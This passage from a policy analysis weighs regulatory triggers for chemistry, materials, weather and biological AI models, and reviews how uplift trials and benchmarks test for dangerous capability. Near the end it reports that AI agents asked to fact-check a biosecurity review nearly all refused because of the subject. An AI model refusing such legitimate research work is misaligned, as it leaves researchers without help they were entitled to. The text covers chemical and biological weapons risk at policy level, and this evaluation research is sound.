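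Some toxicity predictions are accurate. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), cites a system that averaged 87% accuracy on nine toxicity tests covering 190,000 chemicals. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time. But a model that searches for the most toxic molecules will also tend to select those whose toxicity it overestimates. Its accuracy on ordinary chemicals may therefore not show how accurate it is on the molecules it ranks as most toxic.

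### From a molecule to a weapon

Von Csefalvay (2022) published a detailed criticism within weeks, in *A different shade of grey*. Von Csefalvay agreed that drug-design tools had long been open to misuse, but thought it very unlikely that an AI-designed agent would ever be more than a theoretical threat. The models cannot reliably judge whether a chemist could make a molecule at reasonable cost. Many drug candidates look promising on a computer and then fail in trials. A weapon also needs suitable physical properties, which a toxicity score does not measure, and existing agents are already lethal enough that few people have a reason to invent another.

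Blum also thinks terrorists would be unlikely to spend scarce resources on a new agent. States with chemical weapons programmes produced fewer than ten agents in significant quantities during the cold war, which suggests that designing a usable weapon may be as hard as designing a drug. An attacker must also be able to use the agent effectively. The Islamic State had considerable resources and produced a chemical agent, but had little success using it.

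Blum also describes a 2018 case in Germany, in which an Islamic State supporter with no scientific training followed instructions from online contacts to make small amounts of a toxin. The police arrested him before an attack, and Blum doubts that the planned weapon would have worked. A chatbot could have given him such instructions, but a model that only proposes molecules could not. In chemistry, the risk from novices therefore comes mainly from language models, and the leading companies' thresholds for these models already cover chemical as well as biological weapons.

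Other assessments agree that the physical work is still the main obstacle. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) lists expertise, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment that most non-state groups lack. *Revolution or Evolution?* (2026), a study by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) based partly on expert interviews, expects AI to bring "incremental gains" in chemical weapons. It concludes that AI may help newcomers slightly but does not change the calculation for most of them.

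Automation is one of two developments that could weaken this reassurance. The OPCW's advisers note that would-be weapon makers have traditionally needed practical skill that comes only from experience. Software can now plan more of the chemistry, and "cloud laboratories" carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so a customer might need less of this skill.

The other is interest from states, which have more money and can hide their work more easily. Blum expects that a government wanting new chemical weapons would exploit civilian research, perhaps by stealing from a start-up or buying one about to fail. A trigger that required developers to protect their models could make theft harder, but it would not stop a purchase.

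### Chemical and biological harm

Blum disputes OpenAI's 2024 statement that biology is the area of catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry, calling it "highly debateable and probably wrong". Chemical weapons have been the most frequently used weapons of mass destruction in recent years, partly because some agents are fairly easy to make or obtain. Judging by actual use, chemistry therefore deserves more attention than biology.

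Judged by the possible scale of harm, biology has a stronger case for a trigger than chemistry, because chemical harm is not contagious and a larger attack needs more of the chemical. Blum notes that a state can easily hide the small amounts needed for an assassination. Chemical warfare requires munitions, storage and trained troops, which international inspectors are much more likely to notice.

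A chemical attack could exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, it killed more than a dozen people and injured many more. Chemistry therefore meets the condition of having a plausible route to severe harm, although the worst case is much smaller than a pandemic.

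### Compute and controls in chemistry

A compute threshold would be a poor way to find the chemistry models that matter. IBM's MoLFormer-XL, a chemical language model, has roughly 50 million parameters and learned from about 1.1 billion molecules. If each molecule takes about 40 tokens, one pass through the data uses

6 × (5 × 10^7) × (4.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than 1/7,000 of the old biological threshold, and a single Nvidia A100 at its full rated speed could do it in about half a day. Urbina and colleagues likewise concluded that misuse takes little computing power. Models that learn about molecules along with other things can be much larger, but the additional training of one such model, BioMatrix, was still well below 10^23.

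The dangerous chemicals themselves are easier to control. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, the treaty defines three classes of controlled substances but also forbids the use of any toxic chemical solely to harm people. It therefore forbids using an unlisted, newly designed molecule as a weapon. But customs officers and chemical suppliers cannot see a buyer's purpose and depend heavily on lists. Countries in the Australia Group coordinate their export controls on chemicals and equipment, which gives them another chance to stop a purchase.

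The OPCW has been examining how AI might affect this system. OPCW (2025) describes a conference in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2024. A temporary working group then took up the subject. Its 15 members came from universities, industry and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. They worked through 2025 and published their report in March 2026.

None of the report's 16 recommendations is a trigger based on compute or training data. Several are about how the OPCW could use AI, such as to process countries' declarations of their chemical activities. Those about misuse focus on services and users. The report recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. It also recommends that the OPCW help governments recognise signs of misuse and monitor automated laboratories.

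The report's closest equivalent to a capability trigger is "red-flag" tests, which would check a model for highly dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. The working group took this idea from research on biological models and thought it might also suit tools for planning chemical synthesis. The report also lists checking users' identities and blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals as possible measures. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so national governments would have to impose any of these measures.

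Cloud laboratories are a particularly promising place for controls. The working group cites a RAND study that identified only 15 organisations running them, far fewer than the people who could train or download a chemistry model. Like a DNA supplier, a cloud laboratory can check its customers and refuse suspicious requests, whichever model suggested the experiment. This would not stop someone with a private laboratory, though they would still need the chemicals.

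Chemistry therefore meets only one of the three conditions clearly. The evidence that specialised models shorten the route to a weapon is weak, and controls on chemicals and laboratories act closer to the point of harm. Blum recommends preparing changes to the rules but not applying them until the risks are clearer, because there are no known real cases to learn from. Meanwhile, if governments require tests of biological models, they could include the most capable chemistry models too, which NIST's grouping of the two fields would allow.

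### Materials

Materials models can propose far more crystals than anyone could make. In 2023, Google DeepMind used its GNoME model to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later examined some of the results and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Microsoft had a laboratory make one material designed by its MatterGen model. The material's stiffness was within 20% of the target, which is encouraging but is a result for only one material.

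Little published work examines how someone might misuse such models. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, names "dual-use discovery" as a concern, and *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* (2025) warns that models could design hazardous materials. Their examples are toxic substances and unstable compounds, which are chemistry problems.

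Developers of newer models have mostly seen little danger. *CrystalREPA* (2026), on models that generate crystals, reports that it releases no high-risk data or models. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious, warning that people could use targeted design to create materials with harmful environmental, safety or security implications, but it does not say which materials. These brief statements are evidence of what developers believe, not the results of an investigation.

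*Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) considers the risk limited because someone still has to make a predicted structure and study it in a laboratory. Other models may make this work easier. *MSP-LLM* (2026) adapts language models to plan the synthesis of inorganic materials, and its developers also see no significant risk because the models only produce such plans. Each assessment is reasonable for its model alone, but a user could combine the two kinds of model, just as they could combine language models with protein design tools. The user would still need the ingredients, equipment and skill to carry out the plan.

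Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a weapon of mass destruction that someone can build only with access to a particular material. VCDNP finds that AI might help with design and simulation, but that the fundamental challenge is still acquiring and processing fissile material. A model that proposes new crystals does not supply enriched uranium or plutonium.

Better materials could still help armies, which need strong armour, light aircraft and powerful magnets. This is mainly a question of military advantage, which governments already handle through export controls. More than 40 countries coordinate these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose list of civilian goods with military uses has a category for special materials. Many entries describe a material by its performance, so the controls would cover an AI-designed material that passed the specified level, even if nobody knew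 of it when officials wrote the list. Governments can also control ingredients, as China did in April 2025 when it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements. Neither export controls nor a trigger that only required developers to report their models would stop a country from using a material at home.

A compute trigger would be no more useful for materials models than for chemistry models. MatterGen has roughly 50 million parameters and learned from about 600,000 crystal structures, each with at most 20 atoms in its repeating cell. Counting each atom as a token, the usual formula gives about 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP for one pass through the data. The formula fits this kind of model badly, but even if the real figure per pass were 100 times higher and training took 10,000 passes, the total would be 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 28 times below 10^23. Many of the developers are also academic.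 *Open Materials Generation*, for example, used computers from Empire AI, the research consortium that New York exempts from its RAISE Act.

On present evidence, materials models do not justify a separate trigger. Nobody has publicly described a convincing way for a crystal model to lead to mass harm, and governments already control many of the materials that matter most to weapons makers. There may still be risks that are not public, because the people who best understand which materials limit a weapons programme often work on classified projects. A government could ask its own weapons laboratories to assess those risks without requiring anything of developers.

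### Weather

Weather services already rely on AI. Besides Microsoft's Aurora, prominent models include Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) and its successor, GenCast (2024). GraphCast produces a single ten-day forecast, while GenCast produces many possible forecasts so that users can see how likely each outcome is. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model, AIFS, in regular service alongside its physics-based model. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with several AI models, one of which it developed from GraphCast.

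These models took more compute than most chemistry and materials models, but still not much. The developers have published their hardware and training times, from which it is possible to work out the most compute each model could have used if every processor had run at its full rated speed:

| Model | Processors | Training time | Maximum compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 Google TPU v4 | About 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
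| Aurora, main training stage | 32 Nvidia A100 | About 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| GenCast | 32 Google TPU v5 | About 5 days | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP |

The old biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss all three if a government extended it to weather models. The European Commission's example of a weather model, at 10^24 FLOP, would have used almost 50 times the maximum compute for GraphCast.

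Few people have argued that someone could use a weather model as a weapon. VCDNP includes weather analysis among the ways AI might help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. But national weather services publish free forecasts, so a slightly better model would add little for an attacker. Armies have used forecasts since long before AI. A treaty in force since 1978 bans the hostile use of techniques that change the weather, but a forecasting model only predicts it. Weather models do not materially shorten any known route to deliberate harm, so they do not meet the test for a trigger of their own.

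A wrong forecast is a more realistic danger. People may die if a model misses a heatwave or underestimates a storm, and AI models may be especially unreliable for events unlike anything in their training data. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data with all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above removed. The model could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest kind. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This ability is useful for places that have not yet had a severe cyclone, but it does not help forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

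NOAA found a similar weakness in ordinary use. Its new AI model was better than the agency's physics-based model at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength, and a city needs to know both when deciding whether to evacuate.

Relying on similar models could make such errors worse. Many AI weather models, including GraphCast and GenCast, were trained on ERA5, the European centre's reconstruction of past weather. Several services might therefore miss the same event for the same reason, and their predictions would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The European centre runs a physics-based model alongside its AI model, which gives forecasters a better check because the two models work differently.

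A capability trigger would be the wrong remedy for unreliable forecasts because it selects the most capable models, and the danger here comes from models that are not good enough. A compute trigger has the same problem, since a small, poorly trained model might need the closest scrutiny.

Quality standards would suit the problem better. Regulators could require a weather service to publish how well its model predicts rare and record-breaking events, and to keep a second forecasting method available. These duties should depend on how people use a forecast, because an error matters more in a flood warning than in a holiday app. The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach. Separately from its rules for general-purpose models, it treats AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in, for example, electricity supply. A forecasting system that helped keep a power grid safe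 might therefore face strict duties, regardless of how much compute its developer had used.

### When the answers could change

The answer could change soonest for chemistry. If cloud laboratories became common and some accepted orders from unidentified customers, a person with a dangerous design would face fewer practical obstacles to making it. Governments should first require the laboratories to check their customers. If enough laboratories operated in countries that refused to require such checks, regulating the models would become one of the few remaining ways to limit the risk, and the case for a separate trigger would be much stronger.

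As with capability triggers for biological models, the outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. A fair compromise would be for governments to pay for the first assessment of a field and place duties on developers only if that assessment reveals a specific danger. For chemistry, Blum suggests that the European Union fund continuous, fast studies, because a three-year project's results would be out of date before anyone could act on them.

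## How is dangerous capability tested in each field?

A government needs a test that provides evidence of danger if it wants to assess a field before regulating it or to write a capability trigger. Language models have several kinds of test, including controlled trials in real laboratories. Biological models have far fewer, and the best-known public tests of chemistry, materials and weather models measure scientific performance. How far a trigger can rely on any of these tests depends on what the test measures, what it compares the model with, and what else would have to happen before anyone was harmed.

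### Question sets for language models

The cheapest method is to ask a language model questions and mark its answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities. In such comparisons, experts typically get 15 to 30 minutes a question and may use anything except language models and colleagues.

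A high score shows that a model has expert knowledge, but not that a user could turn its answers into a result. Lee and colleagues say that such question sets generally have low external validity for assessing risk, meaning that the scores poorly predict what would happen outside the test. They recommend adding tests in which the model carries out a multi-step task, as in the ABLE benchmark for protein design.

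*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks such as writing code for laboratory robots and designing pieces of DNA that fit together. Every model tested scored above the median human expert on both. The researchers also checked some of the results physically. In three experiments, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequence. This is better evidence of practical ability than a written answer, although the tasks were short and the laboratory was already equipped.

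Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples of models' answers to argue that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They want benchmarks that cover the whole series of tasks such a person would have to complete. However, their examples concern the guidance a model gives, and a trial with real users is needed to find out how much people can do with it.

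### Trials of written plans

Most uplift trials stop at written or computer-based work, as Zhang and colleagues' did, because it is cheaper and nobody handles anything dangerous.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tested an Amazon model with 527 participants before its release. They excluded experts and required at least one relevant college-level course, except in the nuclear group. Some participants wrote an attack plan using only internet search, and others had access to the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a second session. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had contributed.

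Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the threshold. A capability trigger should work roughly like this, with a test result leading to a specific precaution and then to another test.

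The trial also shows why the quality of a model's advice is a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemistry cases they assessed and 68% of the radiological ones, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. A trigger based on the quality of instruction would have applied to the model in all four fields, while one based on uplift would have applied in only one. But nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the uplift figures depend on experts' guesses about what would have worked.

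A much smaller trial from November 2026 used a different baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus without knowing which model they were using, and graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should have. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection considered it as one input when assessing whether releasing Beam would add to the risk.

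A company deciding whether to release a new model can reasonably compare it with an existing one, since a dangerous user could choose the existing model instead. But a legal trigger that used this baseline would let risk build up unnoticed. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the last, the individual increases might not look worrying, but together they would raise it by about 61%. OpenAI avoids this in its threshold for novices by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

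### Trials in the laboratory

A lack of practical skill often stops novices in biology, and only a laboratory trial can measure that skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biological laboratory work. Over three days, they tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

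Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what they could have done alone.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw. Five of the six people who failed on their first attempt failed on the second day, which suggests where help would matter most. While preparing the study, the researchers also tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A written exam would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake.

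The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and participants had to find their own instructions and choose their own supplies. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

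The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce that difference.

The other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through most procedures, even when they did not finish. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made no difference or a fairly large one, but a fourfold improvement is unlikely.

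The trial couldn't be more precise because so few people finished. A standard formula gives the number of participants each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and 7.84 reflects the usual 5% limit on false alarms. If the model doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, about 78 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. Hong and colleagues had expected rates close to these, so their trial was a sensible size. But they would have needed about 320 people per group to detect a doubling from the 6.6% they saw.

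The difficulty of the task therefore matters as much as the number of participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite problem, because people without AI could mostly do the task with some help, which left less room for improvement. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. They also think researchers should give up on statistical significance in such trials and record in detail where people succeed and fail. That is good advice for understanding how a model helps, but a regulator could hardly enforce a legal threshold based on ten people and a set of observations.

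Reports from Hong and colleagues' participants also suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to show than to describe. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and suggested unsuitable supplies. That weakness may already have shrunk, since the models in *ABC-Bench* beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

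Novices may also be the wrong group to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the effect on growing cells, but they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work.

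### Biological models

None of these methods works directly on a protein or DNA model, which cannot read questions or give advice. That also rules out red-teaming, which Halstead describes as trying to get unacceptable outputs from a chatbot. A biological model's designs are also hard to evaluate. An examiner can check an answer about virology against expert knowledge, but the National Academies note that finding out whether an AI-designed protein works requires testing it in a laboratory.

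Testers can instead check a model's predictions against biological data that already exist. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, do this with BioRiskEval, a benchmark for models trained on biological data. It measures three abilities:

- predicting the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans
- predicting how mutations affect such viruses' proteins
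- predicting how severe an infection a virus causes

The second part uses experiments from ProteinGym. The third is the closest to harm, but it would give a regulator the least data, with only 369 examples compared with more than 10 million for the first.

Unlike an ordinary biology benchmark, BioRiskEval concentrates on human viruses, so a model cannot score well just by being good at enzymes. But vaccine developers need the three abilities it tests too. A high score means a model is good at virology, and nobody has established what score would indicate danger. The benchmark also has no human participants, so it cannot show whether a biologist using the model would achieve more than one using older software.

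### Rating tools from their descriptions

The Global Risk Index rates tools without testing them, which lets it cover more of them. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created it to show which AI-enabled biological tools deserve a closer look. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the assessors defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced. They rated each of these on its misusable capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

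RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case review). The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools are open source.

The index is quick to use, doesn't require anyone to produce a dangerous design, and rates tools that do very different jobs on the same scale. But a rating based on a tool's description shows only what the tool could contribute to if it works as described. Developers may exaggerate its accuracy, or it may fail on the viruses that would matter most. It may also have an ability that is missing from the description because its developers never looked for it. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, including assessment by computer, and a red rating is better understood as a reason to test a tool than as a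 test result.

Lee and colleagues used the index in this way to choose the two tools, including ESM3, for their study of language models. But they did not check whether the resulting proteins would work, so the study provides little evidence about whether the tools deserved their ratings.

Including availability in the score makes sense for measuring risk, since more people can misuse an open tool. But in a capability trigger, it could put two tools with the same abilities on different sides of the threshold. A developer could also lower its score by promising restricted access and then publish the weights. A regulator would need to rate capability separately and use availability to decide which precautions to require.

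A fixed index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the assessors studied them. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing an observatory that will update the ratings continuously. Automated searches will look for new tools, a specialised language model will read their technical descriptions, and experts will review the ones that seem most important. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get more detail.

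The project also includes a risk calculator. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and release plans and get back an estimate of its risk and suggested safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which matters because the result will depend on what developers report about their own models. The calculator could still help a small university laboratory that has never considered misuse, and a regulator might accept its result as a first filter if someone checked a sample of the answers.

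### Chemistry, materials and weather

The best-known public benchmarks in these fields measure scientific skill. MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry datasets, tests predictions of properties such as solubility and toxicity. Matbench Discovery tests how well a model identifies stable crystals, and WeatherBench compares forecasts with records of past weather. Developers can use all three to show that a new model is better than an old one, but none was designed to show whether a model is dangerous.

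Toxicity prediction comes closest to a test of hazard, because a model that does it well could help someone find harmful molecules as well as avoid them. But the score doesn't measure the practical obstacles that critics of the 2022 drug-design experiment emphasised.

Public tests of chemical hazard exist for language models. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark includes multiple-choice questions on chemistry, and Gupta and colleagues' trial covered chemical weapons. Specialised chemistry models don't seem to have an established equivalent. The "red-flag" tests that the OPCW's advisers discussed were only a suggestion in March 2026.

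For materials, testers have nothing specific to measure because there is no convincing route to mass harm on the public record. In weather forecasting, the danger is a wrong forecast, so a benchmark of forecasting skill is partly a test for danger. But an average over many ordinary days can hide failures on the few days when a forecast matters most. The experiment that removed strong cyclones from a model's training data tested for this danger better than an average score does.

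| Field and method | What it measures | Compared with | What separates it from real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: question sets | Correct answers | Experts | No user has to act on the answers |
| Language models: written plans | Experts' grades | Internet search or another model | Nobody carries out the plans |
| Language models: laboratory trials | Completed tasks | Internet search | The tasks are harmless and separate |
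| Biological models: BioRiskEval | Predictions about viruses | Existing sequences and laboratory measurements | Nobody uses the predictions to make anything |
| Biological models: Global Risk Index | Capabilities, maturity and availability | A common rating scale | The rating does not test performance |
| Chemistry models: skill benchmarks | Predicted properties, including toxicity | Measured properties | Nobody has to make or use the molecules |
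| Materials models: skill benchmarks | Predicted stability | Physics calculations | No agreed route to mass harm |
| Weather models: skill benchmarks | Forecast errors | Past weather | Average scores can hide rare failures |

### From a test result to an estimate of risk

Even tests of the same kind are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and less consistently consider special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can change a model's risk. GovAI recommends that developers report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response.

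The trials described here differ widely in whom they count as a novice and how they treat safeguards. Novices had no wet-laboratory experience in the Los Alamos trial, up to two weeks of it in Hong and colleagues' trial, and usually at least one relevant college course in Gupta and colleagues' trial. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, so their results reflect what the models can do. Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero on one virology test whenever it refused to answer, so a regulator who saw only the scores could mistake a model that refused to answer for one that was unable to.

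*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. When Turner used AI agents to fact-check the review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject.

An uplift trial measures only part of one term in Anterola and colleagues' risk formula, the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a language model raises the chance of completing one laboratory stage from 20% to 28%, and attackers get through all the other stages 1% of the time. The overall chance of success then rises from 0.2% to 0.28%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm they would do, which no trial with volunteers can measure.

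GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes estimating the missing quantities from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. This is better than treating a benchmark score as a risk estimate, because others can see and challenge the assumptions. But the estimates will stay very uncertain however good the tests become, because there have been so few attacks.

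### What a usable trigger test would need

**Language models** have the most advanced tests, but the best are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. Hong and colleagues' trial offered participants almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. A more practical system would use a cheap test as the trigger and an occasional laboratory trial to check what the test's scores mean. Researchers would run both on the same models, and regulators would set the threshold at the score where laboratory results began to improve substantially. The trials would need a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, and a task that a pilot had shown to be neither too hard nor too easy. They should include both trained biologists and novices, and should test current models with the tools that people actually use.

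**Biological models** need to be tested on what they help a laboratory make. For example, a test could measure what share of a model's designs for a harmless stand-in work. A regulator could compare a new model's result with that of the best existing tool and set a threshold for the improvement. Experts would first have to agree that success with the stand-in is evidence of ability at the dangerous task, which may be harder than running the test. If governments paid for the tests, they could use something like the Global Risk Index to decide which models to test.

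**Chemistry models** need a test that measures more than predicted toxicity. Testers could give trained chemists a set of harmless target properties and measure whether a model helps them find molecules they could make with ordinary equipment. A second test could cover tools that plan the synthesis, and a third could add a language model to operate those tools. Chemists already have good software, so the baseline should be that software rather than an internet search.

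**Materials models** are not ready for a trigger test. If a government's weapons specialists identified a dangerous property, they could privately test whether models made that property easier to achieve.

**Weather models** need to be tested on rare and record-breaking events against a good physics-based forecast. A model needs to reach a minimum score on these tests before a weather service relies on it for warnings.
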